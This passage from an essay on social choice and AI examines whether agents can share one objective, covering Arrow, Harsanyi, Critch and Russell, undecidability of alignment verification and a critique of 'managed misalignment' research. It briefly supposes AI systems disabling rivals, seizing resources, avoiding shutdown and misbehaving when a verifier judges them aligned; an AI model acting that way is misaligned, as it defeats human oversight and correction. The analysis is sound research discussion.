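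- Non-Dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group must always follow.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank X and Y.

With at least three options and a finite number of members, no procedure meets all four.

The general proof is fairly long, but a short one covers procedures that treat all members alike and all options alike. Such a procedure must settle each pair of options by the votes on that pair, so a two-to-one vote must have the same result every time. The river votes form a cycle if the majority wins, and the reverse cycle if the minority wins. The only other possibility is that every two-to-one vote is a tie. But if Cleo changes her ranking to match Ann's, the dam ties with both the port and the reserve. The port and the reserve should then tie with each other, yet all three agents prefer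 the port to the reserve. Arrow showed that procedures that favour some members or options also fail, unless one member is a dictator.

Points systems avoid the circle by giving up the last condition. Suppose a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a third choice none. Three agents rank the dam first, the port second and the reserve third, and two rank the port first, the reserve second and the dam third. The port beats the dam by 7 points to 6. If the last two agents move the reserve to the bottom of their lists, the dam beats the port by 8 to 7, although no agent has changed its preference between the dam and the port. An agent could change the result by lying about an option that has no chance of winning.

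A group could also limit which rankings its members have. Suppose the options lie along a line, like budgets from small to large, and each member likes an option less the further it lies from that member's favourite in either direction. Such preferences are single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces a consistent ranking for any odd number of voters. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no way of lining up the options makes the preferences in Condorcet's paradox single-peaked. Nobody with single-peaked preferences puts the middle of three options last, but in the river example each plan is last on somebody's list. A designer of minds might be able to give them all single-peaked preferences about one issue, but a civilisation's choices probably don't fit on one line.

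Arrow's procedures also ignore how strongly members prefer one plan to another. Suppose Ann rates the dam 10, the port 9 and the reserve 0. Ben rates the port 10, the reserve 2 and the dam 0, and Cleo rates the reserve 10, the dam 3 and the port 0. The totals are 19 for the port, 13 for the dam and 12 for the reserve. Ranking plans by their totals can't produce a cycle, and comparing two plans requires only the members' ratings of those two.

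But if we multiply Cleo's numbers by three, which doesn't change her choices, the reserve wins with 32. The sum is meaningful only if a point is worth the same to everyone. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when a procedure can use each member's utilities but cannot compare them between members.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley suggested that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because he said it depends on being unable to compare members' preferences and on requiring that members have no reason to lie. The second condition belongs more to a related theorem about voting by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. Being able to read each other's programs might well stop AIs from lying. It is less clear that it would make their utilities comparable, because an AI could know another's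 utility function exactly and still not know how much one unit of it should count.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If the members can agree on how to compare their utilities, another theorem shows what form their joint objective must take. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace it to a 1955 paper in which John Harsanyi applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's decision theory to whole societies. It has three premises:

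1. Each member's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. The group's preferences meet them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The last premise, Pareto indifference, keeps the group from having aims of its own. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi even called it the "individualism postulate". From these premises it follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which Mongin (1994) writes in the form

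U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The a's are the weights on the members' utilities, and b only shifts the zero point of the group's utility scale. If the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, the weights can all be chosen to be zero or positive.

We can see why from a group of two. Each lottery gives the members a pair of expected utilities. The group must value any two lotteries with the same pair equally, because both members are indifferent between them. Suppose it values (0, 0) at 0, (1, 0) at 3 and (0, 1) at 2. A fair coin toss between the last two gives each member 0.5, and since the group maximises expected utility, it must value the toss at 2.5. It must then value anything else that gives each member 0.5 at 2.5 too. The same argument works for other odds, so the group's utility is always 3u₁ + 2u₂.

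A group that judged every option by its worst-off member would break the second premise. It would value (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 0 each but a coin toss between them at 0.5, even though the average of its values for the two outcomes is 0.

A joint objective is therefore easy to define under Harsanyi's theorem. Almost any choice of weights will do, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to another. Even a weight of 1 for one member and 0 for everyone else satisfies the premises. Wei Dai's merging AIs would have to settle their weights by bargaining.

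Equal weights are meaningful only if the members' ratings are on a common scale. One proposal is to set each member's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Suppose one agent rates a bridge 10 and a telescope 0, and another does the reverse. On the common scale, the two projects tie. Then a canal is added to the options, which the first agent rates −10 and the second 0. The first agent's scaled ratings become 1 for the bridge, 0.5 for the telescope and 0 for the canal, while the second agent's are 0, 1 and 0. The telescope now wins by 1.5 to 1, even though neither agent prefers the canal to either of the other projects. Other scales have similar faults.

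Harsanyi thought his theorems gave utilitarianism a new foundation. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), people first acclaimed them as pathbreaking contributions to social ethics, but Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to it. Sen argued, roughly, that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes how people choose between risks, which may not measure how well their lives go. This objection matters less for a group that only wants to act on its members' preferences. Harsanyi's original theorem also concerns one fixed set of preferences, so the weights on members' utilities could change whenever a member's tastes did. Mongin proved a version that covers every set of preferences the members might have, and argued that at least one of Sen's main objections had been answered.

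### Fairness and incomplete rankings

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum ignores fairness. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and the group thinks giving it to either would be equally good. Tossing a coin for the dose then has the same expected utility as giving it to the first patient. Most people would prefer the coin, because it gives the second patient a chance. To agree with them, the group would have to violate Independence.

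Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the outcomes are incompletely described. Losing a fair draw is different from being passed over, and a group that cares about the difference can give the two outcomes different utilities. It can then prefer the coin toss without violating any axiom. However, a group that can always describe its outcomes more finely can make nearly any behaviour look consistent. But Diamond's view seems to need finer descriptions too. If the first patient wins the toss, the group again has to choose between handing over the dose and tossing a coin, and whatever made the first toss better should make another toss better too. The group can justify stopping only if it counts the second patient's earlier chance as part of the outcome.

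The forum essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers a related proposal to add a term for equality to the sum. It argues that our intuitions about distributing goods are a poor guide to distributing utility. If each of two people gets 20 units of utility from half a cake and 30 from a whole one, sharing the cake produces 40 and giving it to one person produces 30, so the plain sum already favours sharing. This argument doesn't help with Diamond's patients, because half a dose may cure nobody.

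Completeness, the requirement that every pair of options be ranked, is a more serious difficulty. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, allows both the members and the group to leave some options unranked. A group might then weight its members' utilities using a range of weights instead of a single set, and prefer one option to another only if it is better under every weighting in the range. Suppose A's weight can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and B has the rest. The group would take one unit of utility from B to give A three, but it would have no view about taking one from B to give A one. Such a group can respect unanimity and still have no single objective, because it can't settle every trade-off.

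### When the members disagree about facts

In Harsanyi's lotteries, everybody accepts the same odds. Suppose instead that two farmers, A and B, disagree about the chance of rain tomorrow. A thinks the probability is 0.9, and B thinks it is 0.1. They will divide a harvest that the rain won't affect, and each cares only about the size of their own share.

They could give all of it to A if it rains and all of it to B if it doesn't. Each then expects 0.9 of the harvest, compared with 0.5 from an even split, so both prefer the bet. (They can't both be right, because their expectations add up to 1.8 harvests.)

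Suppose the farmers hand the decision to an agent with one probability of rain and fixed weights on their two shares. If the weights differ, the agent does best to give the whole harvest to the farmer with more weight, whatever the weather. If the weights are equal, it rates every split the same. Either way, it has no reason to prefer the bet that both farmers want.

Giving the agent a compromise between the farmers' beliefs doesn't help. Suppose it thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and gives A a weight of 0.6 and B 0.4. Someone proposes replacing an even split with a plan that gives A 55 per cent of the harvest if it rains and 10 per cent if it doesn't, with the rest going to B. By their own beliefs, A expects 50.5 per cent and B expects 85.5 per cent, so both prefer the change. But the agent values the new plan at 0.474 and the even split at 0.5, so it refuses. An agent that favours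 A will accept every change that both farmers want only if it thinks the probability of rain is at least 0.9. If it favours B, the probability must be at most 0.1. So if its estimate has to lie between the farmers' own, the agent must adopt the beliefs of whichever farmer it favours to accept every such change.

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this is a general problem. They considered procedures for turning the members' beliefs and utilities into those of a group that maximises expected utility. No procedure can satisfy all of these premises:

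- It works for every combination of beliefs and utilities that the members might have.
- It derives the group's probabilities only from the members' probabilities, and the group's utilities only from their utilities.
- If the members all have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator.

In 1995, Philippe Mongin proved a similar result for a single group, without requiring a procedure that also works for other groups. He assumed that the members and the group each maximise expected utility by their own beliefs, that the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, and that the members differ enough in both beliefs and tastes. The group must then copy one member's beliefs and tastes. If it must also respond to the others whenever that member is indifferent, no group ranking is possible.

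The premise about unanimity is the easiest to doubt. The farmers agree on the bet only because they disagree about the weather, and Mongin later called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler required a group to respect unanimity only when the choice depends on events to which everyone gives the same probability. The group can then have a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, both weighted averages of the members' own.

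People who disagree about facts can still have a joint objective if they are willing to give up bets that they all want. A government choosing for its citizens may have good reason to refuse such bets, but two agents negotiating a merger may not want to give them up, because each would expect to do better with the bet.

### Weights that follow the evidence

A joint objective can also be defined so that it keeps the bets. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what policy a machine should follow if two parties with different beliefs and utilities built it together. Each party judges a policy by the utility it expects under its own beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017) present the same result in a slightly different form in *Servant of Many Masters*.

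Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights, w_A and w_B, such that at every step the machine chooses the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

P_A is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to the machine's observations so far, given its actions. E_A is the utility A would expect from the action after seeing the same evidence. P_B and E_B are the same quantities for B. The machine therefore uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party, and gives more weight to whichever party predicted the evidence better.

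With equal starting weights, rain multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and B's by 0.1. A's share then counts nine times as much as B's, so A gets the harvest. If it stays dry, B gets it. This is the bet both farmers wanted. Unequal starting weights produce the same bet, provided neither farmer starts with less than 0.1. If A started with 0.05, B would get the harvest even in the rain, because 0.95 × 0.1 is more than 0.05 × 0.9.

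The weights can change a lot over time. If each farmer made the same prediction for each of three days, treating the days as independent, and it rained on all three, A would count 729 times as much as B, whether A understood the weather or was just lucky.

Critch and Russell's own example uses the cake from the argument about equality. Half the cake is worth 20 to either person, and the whole is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about its colour. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each of them expects 27. A machine with fixed weights would give the whole cake to Alice if her weight were above two-thirds and to Bob if her weight were below one-third. In between, it would split the cake, for 20 each. Equal weights therefore don't leave the machine indifferent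 here, but it still doesn't choose the better policy. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two of these options tie, but however the machine breaks the tie, somebody still expects 20 or less.

The theorem relies on the machine being able to choose between policies at random, which makes any mixture of two achievable results achievable too. The set of results, plotted as pairs of expected utilities, therefore has no dents, so every Pareto-optimal point on its edge maximises some weighted sum. This is close to the argument for Harsanyi's theorem, except that each farmer's expected utility now depends on that farmer's own probabilities. When the machine chooses an action after seeing some evidence, those probabilities remain in the sum as P_A and P_B. If the farmers have the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the weights never shift and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

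The result makes the strong assumption that both parties know each other's beliefs and have no wish to change their own. If A found out that B had read a reliable weather forecast, A should revise its estimate before betting the harvest on it. Critch lists this as an open problem, and suggests that one party might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. He also points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. Like Harsanyi's theorem, his does not determine the starting weights.

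### Whether such a machine is unified

A machine whose priorities change with the weather can still be described as having a single objective. Critch and Russell prove that its policy is also the best policy for one ordinary agent in an imaginary situation where someone tosses a hidden coin before anything else happens. If the coin lands one way, the world works as A believes and A's utility function is the right one to maximise. If it lands the other way, the same is true of B. The coin's odds are the starting weights. When it rains, the agent becomes more confident that the coin fell A's way, so it serves A.

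This agent has one set of probabilities and one utility function. Two copies of it with the same evidence would always agree, so a population of them would pass the test for unity, which is that it makes no difference which member decides.

The objective is odd, though, because it depends on a coin that doesn't exist. Critch calls the coin a fiction that links what is true with what ought to happen. The machine can't decide who should have the harvest until it knows the weather, although the weather doesn't affect what either farmer would do with the food. It ranks "A gets the harvest after rain" and "A gets the harvest after a dry day" differently. As in the reply to Diamond, the joint objective exists only if we describe outcomes in enough detail.

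The machine also avoids the impossibility theorems this way. Hylland and Zeckhauser required that the joint beliefs depend only on the farmers' beliefs, and the joint utilities only on their utilities. The machine doesn't meet this requirement, because it treats A's prediction of rain as a reason to give weight to A's utilities.

The farmers are no more unified than before. After a night of rain, B would like to cancel the agreement. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. A merger unites the parties only if it binds them permanently.

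### Principles that conflict

A joint ranking can fail even if nobody disagrees, because people may share principles that contradict one another. Eckersley discusses several such results from population ethics, which asks how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. In one of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four appealing principles lead round in a circle. With some illustrative numbers for how well people's lives go, the worlds might be:

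| World | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at 100 |
| 2 | The same million at 101, and 1 billion more at 1 |
| 3 | All 1.001 billion at 2 |
| 4 | All 1.001 billion at 3 |

World 2 is at least as good as World 1, because it makes everybody in World 1 better off and adds only lives worth living. World 3 is at least as good as World 2, because it removes great inequality and helps the vast majority. World 4 is better than World 3, because everyone is better off. But many people also think that a sufficiently happy population is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which makes World 1 at least as good as World 4. No complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four principles.

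Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about some comparisons between outcomes, rather than have a complete ranking of them. He proved two results about how uncertain they would have to be.

If the system leaves some comparisons open, it must leave open at least two in each circle. If it left open only the comparison between World 1 and World 4, the other three comparisons would still imply that World 4 was better.

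If the system instead assigns a probability to each possible complete ranking, then for a circle of n steps, at least one principle has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one step of the circle, so the n probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and can't all be below 1/n. For the four worlds, at least one principle has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated. The river example has three steps, so the bound is one-third. Picking Ann, Ben or Cleo at random and using that agent's ranking meets this bound exactly, because one of the three agents disagrees with each majority view.

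An agent that leaves comparisons open has no single objective by definition. If it instead assigns probabilities to the possible rankings, whether it has a single objective depends on how it chooses. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action's lead over the next is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. If it gave each ranking a utility function and maximised the average, it would again be maximising a weighted sum, which is a single objective.

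He also proposed two conjectures. The totalitarian convergence conjecture is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended, meaning that more is always better, will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. The pluralistic non-convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do this unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

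Eckersley proved neither conjecture, and the second seems doubtful. An agent that doesn't yet know what it wants has good reason to gather resources and keep its options open. Anyone who could switch it off would threaten nearly every objective it might have, so the exception could cover most of the cases people worry about. The first conjecture is more plausible, but an agent that is certain of its objective could still leave others alone if they were useful or too dangerous to attack.

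### Fairness between stakeholders

In 1970 Sen found another circular ranking, which arises when members have authority over their own affairs. Suppose two neighbouring farmers, North and South, must decide whether to spray a pesticide. North wants nobody to spray, but if somebody must, North would rather do it carefully than leave it to South. South wants one of the fields sprayed, preferably North's, so that North pays.

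If each farmer decides about their own field, then no spraying ranks above spraying North's field, and spraying South's field ranks above no spraying. But both farmers would rather spray North's field than South's. Respecting their rights and their unanimous preference therefore ranks the three options in a circle, even though there are only two farmers and neither is confused.

Henselmans and colleagues argue in the manuscript *Unified AI alignment is impossible* (2026) that a single AI system cannot be fairly aligned with several stakeholders. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) restate that conclusion in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They add that when every stakeholder prefers one option and every relevant authority permits it, paradoxes like Sen's can't arise, and a coherent system should choose that option. This covers only the easy cases, since stakeholders need a joint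 ranking mainly for choices on which they disagree.

The word "fairly" matters because North and South could agree on weights, or toss a coin, and give their AI a workable objective, but it would sometimes overrule one of them about their own field. The Aithos Foundation, where Henselmans and his colleagues work, goes further and calls a single universal value system both impossible and undesirable. Sen's circle supports a narrower conclusion, that no ranking can respect both everyone's authority and everyone's agreement in every case.

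Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion about language models. When groups make conflicting moral judgments about the same action in the same situation, no single policy can satisfy them all, apart from degenerate ones. This is almost true by definition, because if one group requires an action and another forbids it, a policy must go against one of them. More interestingly, they argue that combining the groups' judgments can produce a policy that conflicts with every group's judgments. Suppose three groups each approve of two actions out of three, and each rejects a different one. A majority approves of each action, so majority rule would allow all three, which no group wants. Habib and colleagues would replace universal alignment with explicit procedures that make disagreement visible.

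### One function without one goal

In the cases so far, somebody had to construct the joint objective. But sometimes a single function that nobody designed describes what independent agents do. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley analysed such cases in *Potential Games* (1996). A game has a potential if we can assign a number to each combination of moves so that, whenever one player alone changes its move, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

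The Prisoner's Dilemma has a potential. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector. If we start at 0 for mutual cooperation, the numbers are:

| Outcome | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 6 |
| One defects | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 2 |

As each player improves its own position, the two end up maximising this function. Neither player wants it maximised, and both would be better off at its minimum. An observer who saw only their moves might still mistake them for a single agent that wanted mutual defection.

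Traffic works in a similar way. Suppose ten drivers can take a motorway, which always takes ten minutes, or a lane, which takes one minute for each car on it. If five take each route, they spend 75 minutes in total. But a driver on the motorway could switch to the lane and arrive in six minutes, and others would gain by following until the lane has nine cars. The drivers then spend 91 minutes in total, and nobody can save time by switching. The game has a potential, so if drivers switch one at a time and only to save themselves time, they eventually stop. The outcome is predictable, but it takes the group 16 minutes longer than the even split.

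Other games have no potential. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. If both show heads, the other player gains 2 points by switching to tails. The matcher then gains 2 by switching to tails, the other player gains 2 by going back to heads, and the matcher gains 2 by doing the same. Both now show heads again, after gains totalling 8 points. A potential would have to be 8 higher than before at the same pair of moves, so there can't be one.

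In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the switching player's payoff changes by 2, 1, −1 and −2 around the same kind of loop, and these changes cancel. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has a potential whenever the changes cancel around every loop in which two players each switch and switch back. This condition doesn't depend on the number of players, so a game with a million drivers can have a potential even though some two-player games with opposed interests do not.

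A potential describes only what happens when players change their moves separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is highest when both players defect, but if they could make a binding agreement, they would both cooperate. The players also fail the test for unity, because either one, if it could choose both moves, would defect and have the other cooperate. It would therefore matter a great deal which player had the choice.

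## Whether a joint objective can be computed and agreed

Critch and Russell's formula defines what a machine should maximise, but the machine still has to work out which action scores highest. Suppose a civilisation with one agreed objective must choose which of 300 possible projects to build, and the value of each depends on which others it builds. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For many problems of this kind, nobody knows a method that always finds the best combination in a reasonable time.

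Agents with the same objective could therefore choose differently, just as two chess programs choose different moves although both play to win. This need not divide them, because if one agent finds a better plan, the others can often verify this much more easily than they could have found the plan, and they have every reason to adopt it. But they can't check everything, so they need to know whether the other agents really serve the joint objective.

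### Programs that no procedure can settle

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if we gave it its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When we give D its own text, H's output about D must be wrong, so H can't exist.

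In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever launch a missile. To find out whether program P stops, we could write a new program that simulates P harmlessly and launches a missile if the simulation ends. The new program launches a missile if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

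*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses an argument like Turing's to argue that no verifier can work for all AI models. Suppose a model runs the verifier on itself, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong either way. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to conclude that alignment is undecidable for any AI able to run arbitrary programs. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, but the preprint points out that safety depends on what a system does.

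Both arguments are correct about verifiers that must give the right answer for every program, but they don't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. A verifier that may answer "don't know" avoids the trick, because it can give that answer about the opponent's model. The civilisation can then refuse to run the model without working out what it would do.

Programmers already design some programs to be verifiable. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein published a proof that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, did what its specification required. The code was about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000. A population could ask every new member to supply a proof of this kind, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. It would have to turn away trustworthy agents that couldn't prove they were trustworthy, and it might fall behind less strict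 rivals.

The seL4 team also had a precise specification to work from, but nobody has one for "serves the joint objective". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that training with reward models, preference data or written principles shifts the alignment problem to the specification.

Strictly, undecidability applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A computer with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. We could therefore find out in principle whether it ever stops by waiting, but the wait could be impractically long.

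Verifying the properties of a neural network can take a great deal of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues about networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would also quickly solve a huge range of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that verification is harder still for a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind most language models. Any general method for verifying these transformers must sometimes use memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

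These results describe the worst cases. Narrow alignment problems may still be solvable under restricted conditions, according to the preprint. A designer could avoid the worst cases by building agents that are easy to check. Nobody knows how much less capable such agents would have to be, but the answer matters more than the halting problem to whether a civilisation could verify its members.

### Trusting a successor

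A unified population also has to stay unified when its members build new agents or redesign themselves. Tivy's Palladium essay appeals to proofs that reasoning systems can't fully verify themselves. The best known are Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which apply to any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic and has rules a computer could check. Such a system can't prove some true statements, and it can't prove its own consistency.

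*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes that an AI could be safe in some respect without anyone being able to prove it within a given framework. But the theorem doesn't imply that the unprovable facts are the ones we care about. Engineers can prove that a particular circuit adds correctly even though arithmetic has unprovable truths.

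Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) how the limits could affect an agent that builds a successor. An agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor that makes decisions in the same way, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor would follow the same rule using the same proof system. The agent can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it needs a general assurance that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe.

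Löb's theorem helps programs that read each other's code to cooperate, but it is also an obstacle to an agent trusting its own proofs. If an agent could prove "if there is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe" about every action, it could prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. So an agent with a reliable proof system can't assure itself that every action it proves safe is safe.

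An agent can approve a successor with a slightly weaker proof system, because it can prove that the weaker system is reliable. But each later successor would need a weaker system than the one before it. If the first agent's system were 100 levels above the weakest usable one, the line would have to stop after 100 generations.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. They did not resolve how agents that reason with probabilities should approve successors.

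In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made progress on part of this with *Logical Induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats each probability as a price in a market of simulated traders, and sets the prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, a reasoner using the method comes to trust its own future beliefs, in a precise sense. It also becomes confident that its axioms won't lead to a contradiction within a specified number of steps, even though it can't prove that they never will.

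The method is far too slow to use, and "the long run" has no useful upper limit. It is also a theory of belief, so it leaves open whether a successor would keep its predecessor's aims.

The limits set by Gödel's and Löb's theorems do less damage to unity than they first appear to, and are mainly a problem for someone who wants a permanent guarantee. An agent that copies itself exactly relies on no new axioms, and if its proof system is unreliable, it is already in trouble. Mathematicians trust arithmetic without proving its consistency from within. An agent that accepted strong evidence instead of proof would run a small risk of error with each successor. Like a small yearly risk of breaking up, this would matter mainly over very long periods.

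### The argument for managed misalignment

A group led by Hector Zenil of King's College London draws a much stronger conclusion from the halting problem. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), the group argues that fully aligning AI with humans is mathematically impossible. It proposes that people instead encourage competing AI systems with different, partly overlapping goals. The group calls this variety "agentic neurodivergence" and the strategy "managed misalignment".

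The claim became more prominent between versions of the paper. In the May 2025 version, the detailed argument from the halting problem appears under the heading "Limitations", where the group uses it to explain why they couldn't establish whether the differences they saw between models would last. In the journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (April 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues call the same argument a formal mathematical proof. According to a statement at the front, the research proves that perfect alignment is unattainable "under fundamental computational limits", particularly if AI models become general enough.

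The argument itself hardly changed. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, set it out as follows:

1. An AI agent converges if its outputs eventually settle into a stable pattern.
2. For any program, we can imagine an agent that simulates it. The agent's outputs settle down if the program stops, and keep changing if it doesn't.
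3. A procedure that could tell whether any agent converges would therefore solve the halting problem.
4. So no procedure can tell whether any given AI agent converges.

This is a valid proof that no procedure works for every possible agent, but alignment may still be possible, for two reasons. First, the agent in the argument is contrived for the proof, and the result leaves open whether people can predict the agents they actually build. Second, an agent can be unpredictable in one respect and well behaved in another. Imagine a thermostat that always keeps the room at 20 degrees and also simulates some program, whose results have no effect on the temperature. The thermostat does what its owner wants even if nobody can tell whether the simulation will ever end.

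If the argument did rule out control, it would also rule out the proposed remedy, managed misalignment, which depends on people and AIs steering other AIs away from harm. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say in the supplement that the same proof makes it equally impossible to steer an AI's behaviour. The journal version describes that steering as "soft controllability", a much weaker kind of control than the proof denies. But once we allow this weaker kind, the proof is no longer a reason to prefer many competing systems to one well-tested system.

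A separate argument for variety is that if independent agents have unrelated goals, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. With five agents and a 10 per cent chance each, it is 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one turns harmful is about 41 per cent, and this rises with each added agent. Which figure matters depends on whether the other agents could stop a harmful one.

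Unrelated goals also don't make agents independent. Two AIs that want different things could both benefit from seizing the same power stations. The group suggests that similarities between commercial models may come from shared biases in their training data.

### The debates

The journal version reports an experiment to test whether misalignment makes a population of AIs more resilient. The group gave language models roles with different priorities, such as human welfare, balancing ecology and the economy, or maximising efficiency. The models then debated ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth.

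The group ran the debates once with commercial models and once with open ones. In the commercial debates, a human expert tried to provoke the models into extreme positions. In the open debates, two of the models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, did this instead. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or a run of repetitive turns. The group analysed 1,029 comments in all.

Their main measure, an opinion stability index, gives a weight of 0.4 to how closely a comment's meaning matches the recent conversation, 0.3 to how little its complexity has changed since the previous comment, and 0.3 to how little its emotional tone has changed. A drop below a threshold counts as a change of opinion. The group then attributed the change to a provocateur if the provocateur had made similar comments shortly before, or if the drops followed changes in the provocateur's comments.

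By this measure, the commercial models rarely changed their opinions, while the open models often did. The comments in the commercial debates fell into at most about five clusters of meaning at a time, compared with more than 12 in the open debates. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open models' diversity makes them more resilient, because it prevents harmful convergence. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) adds that commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity made them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong.

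The index probably does not measure opinions. Suppose a debater keeps the same view but makes a new point in a sharper tone. If the three parts of the index score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 0.16 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.49. This is just under the default threshold of 0.5, so the comment could count as a change of opinion. The complexity score is also crude. It breaks the text into blocks of four binary digits, and almost any long comment contains all 16 possible blocks, so the score mostly rises with length.

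The group checked a sample of the results themselves and adjusted the index accordingly. In the 2025 version, ChatGPT also labelled how risky each comment was, although it was one of the debaters.

The comparison between commercial and open models has other problems. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues name 13 open models in their 2025 results but only five commercial ones, and more speakers would probably produce more clusters of meaning. The open debates also had two artificial provocateurs, while the commercial debates had one human. So we can't tell whether openness, the number of speakers or the kind of provocation caused the difference. The researchers also classify Meta's LLaMA as commercial, though Meta lets people download it.

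Even a perfect measure of opinion would not have tested the main claim, that diversity stops one AI from dominating. The original design called for an environment with resources, cooperative tasks and possible conflict, but the reported results come from conversations, in which no model could seize anything or stop another from doing so. The debates also tested whether provocation could push models out of alignment, but not whether anyone could realign a misaligned model.

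Some of the results could count against the proposal. Two open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the subversive models. Easily influenced members may make a population easier to correct, but they also make it easier to corrupt. Explicit agreements also outnumbered disagreements, by 123 in the commercial debates and by 90 in the open ones, despite the roles and the provocateurs. The 2025 version acknowledges some convergence in values and suggests that guardrails or training on human values may explain it.

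### The cost of reaching agreement

Even perfectly honest agents could need too much communication to reach agreement. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how much they would need. His work builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who start with the same prior must have equal estimates if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that two people with the same prior could get close to agreement after a modest number of messages.

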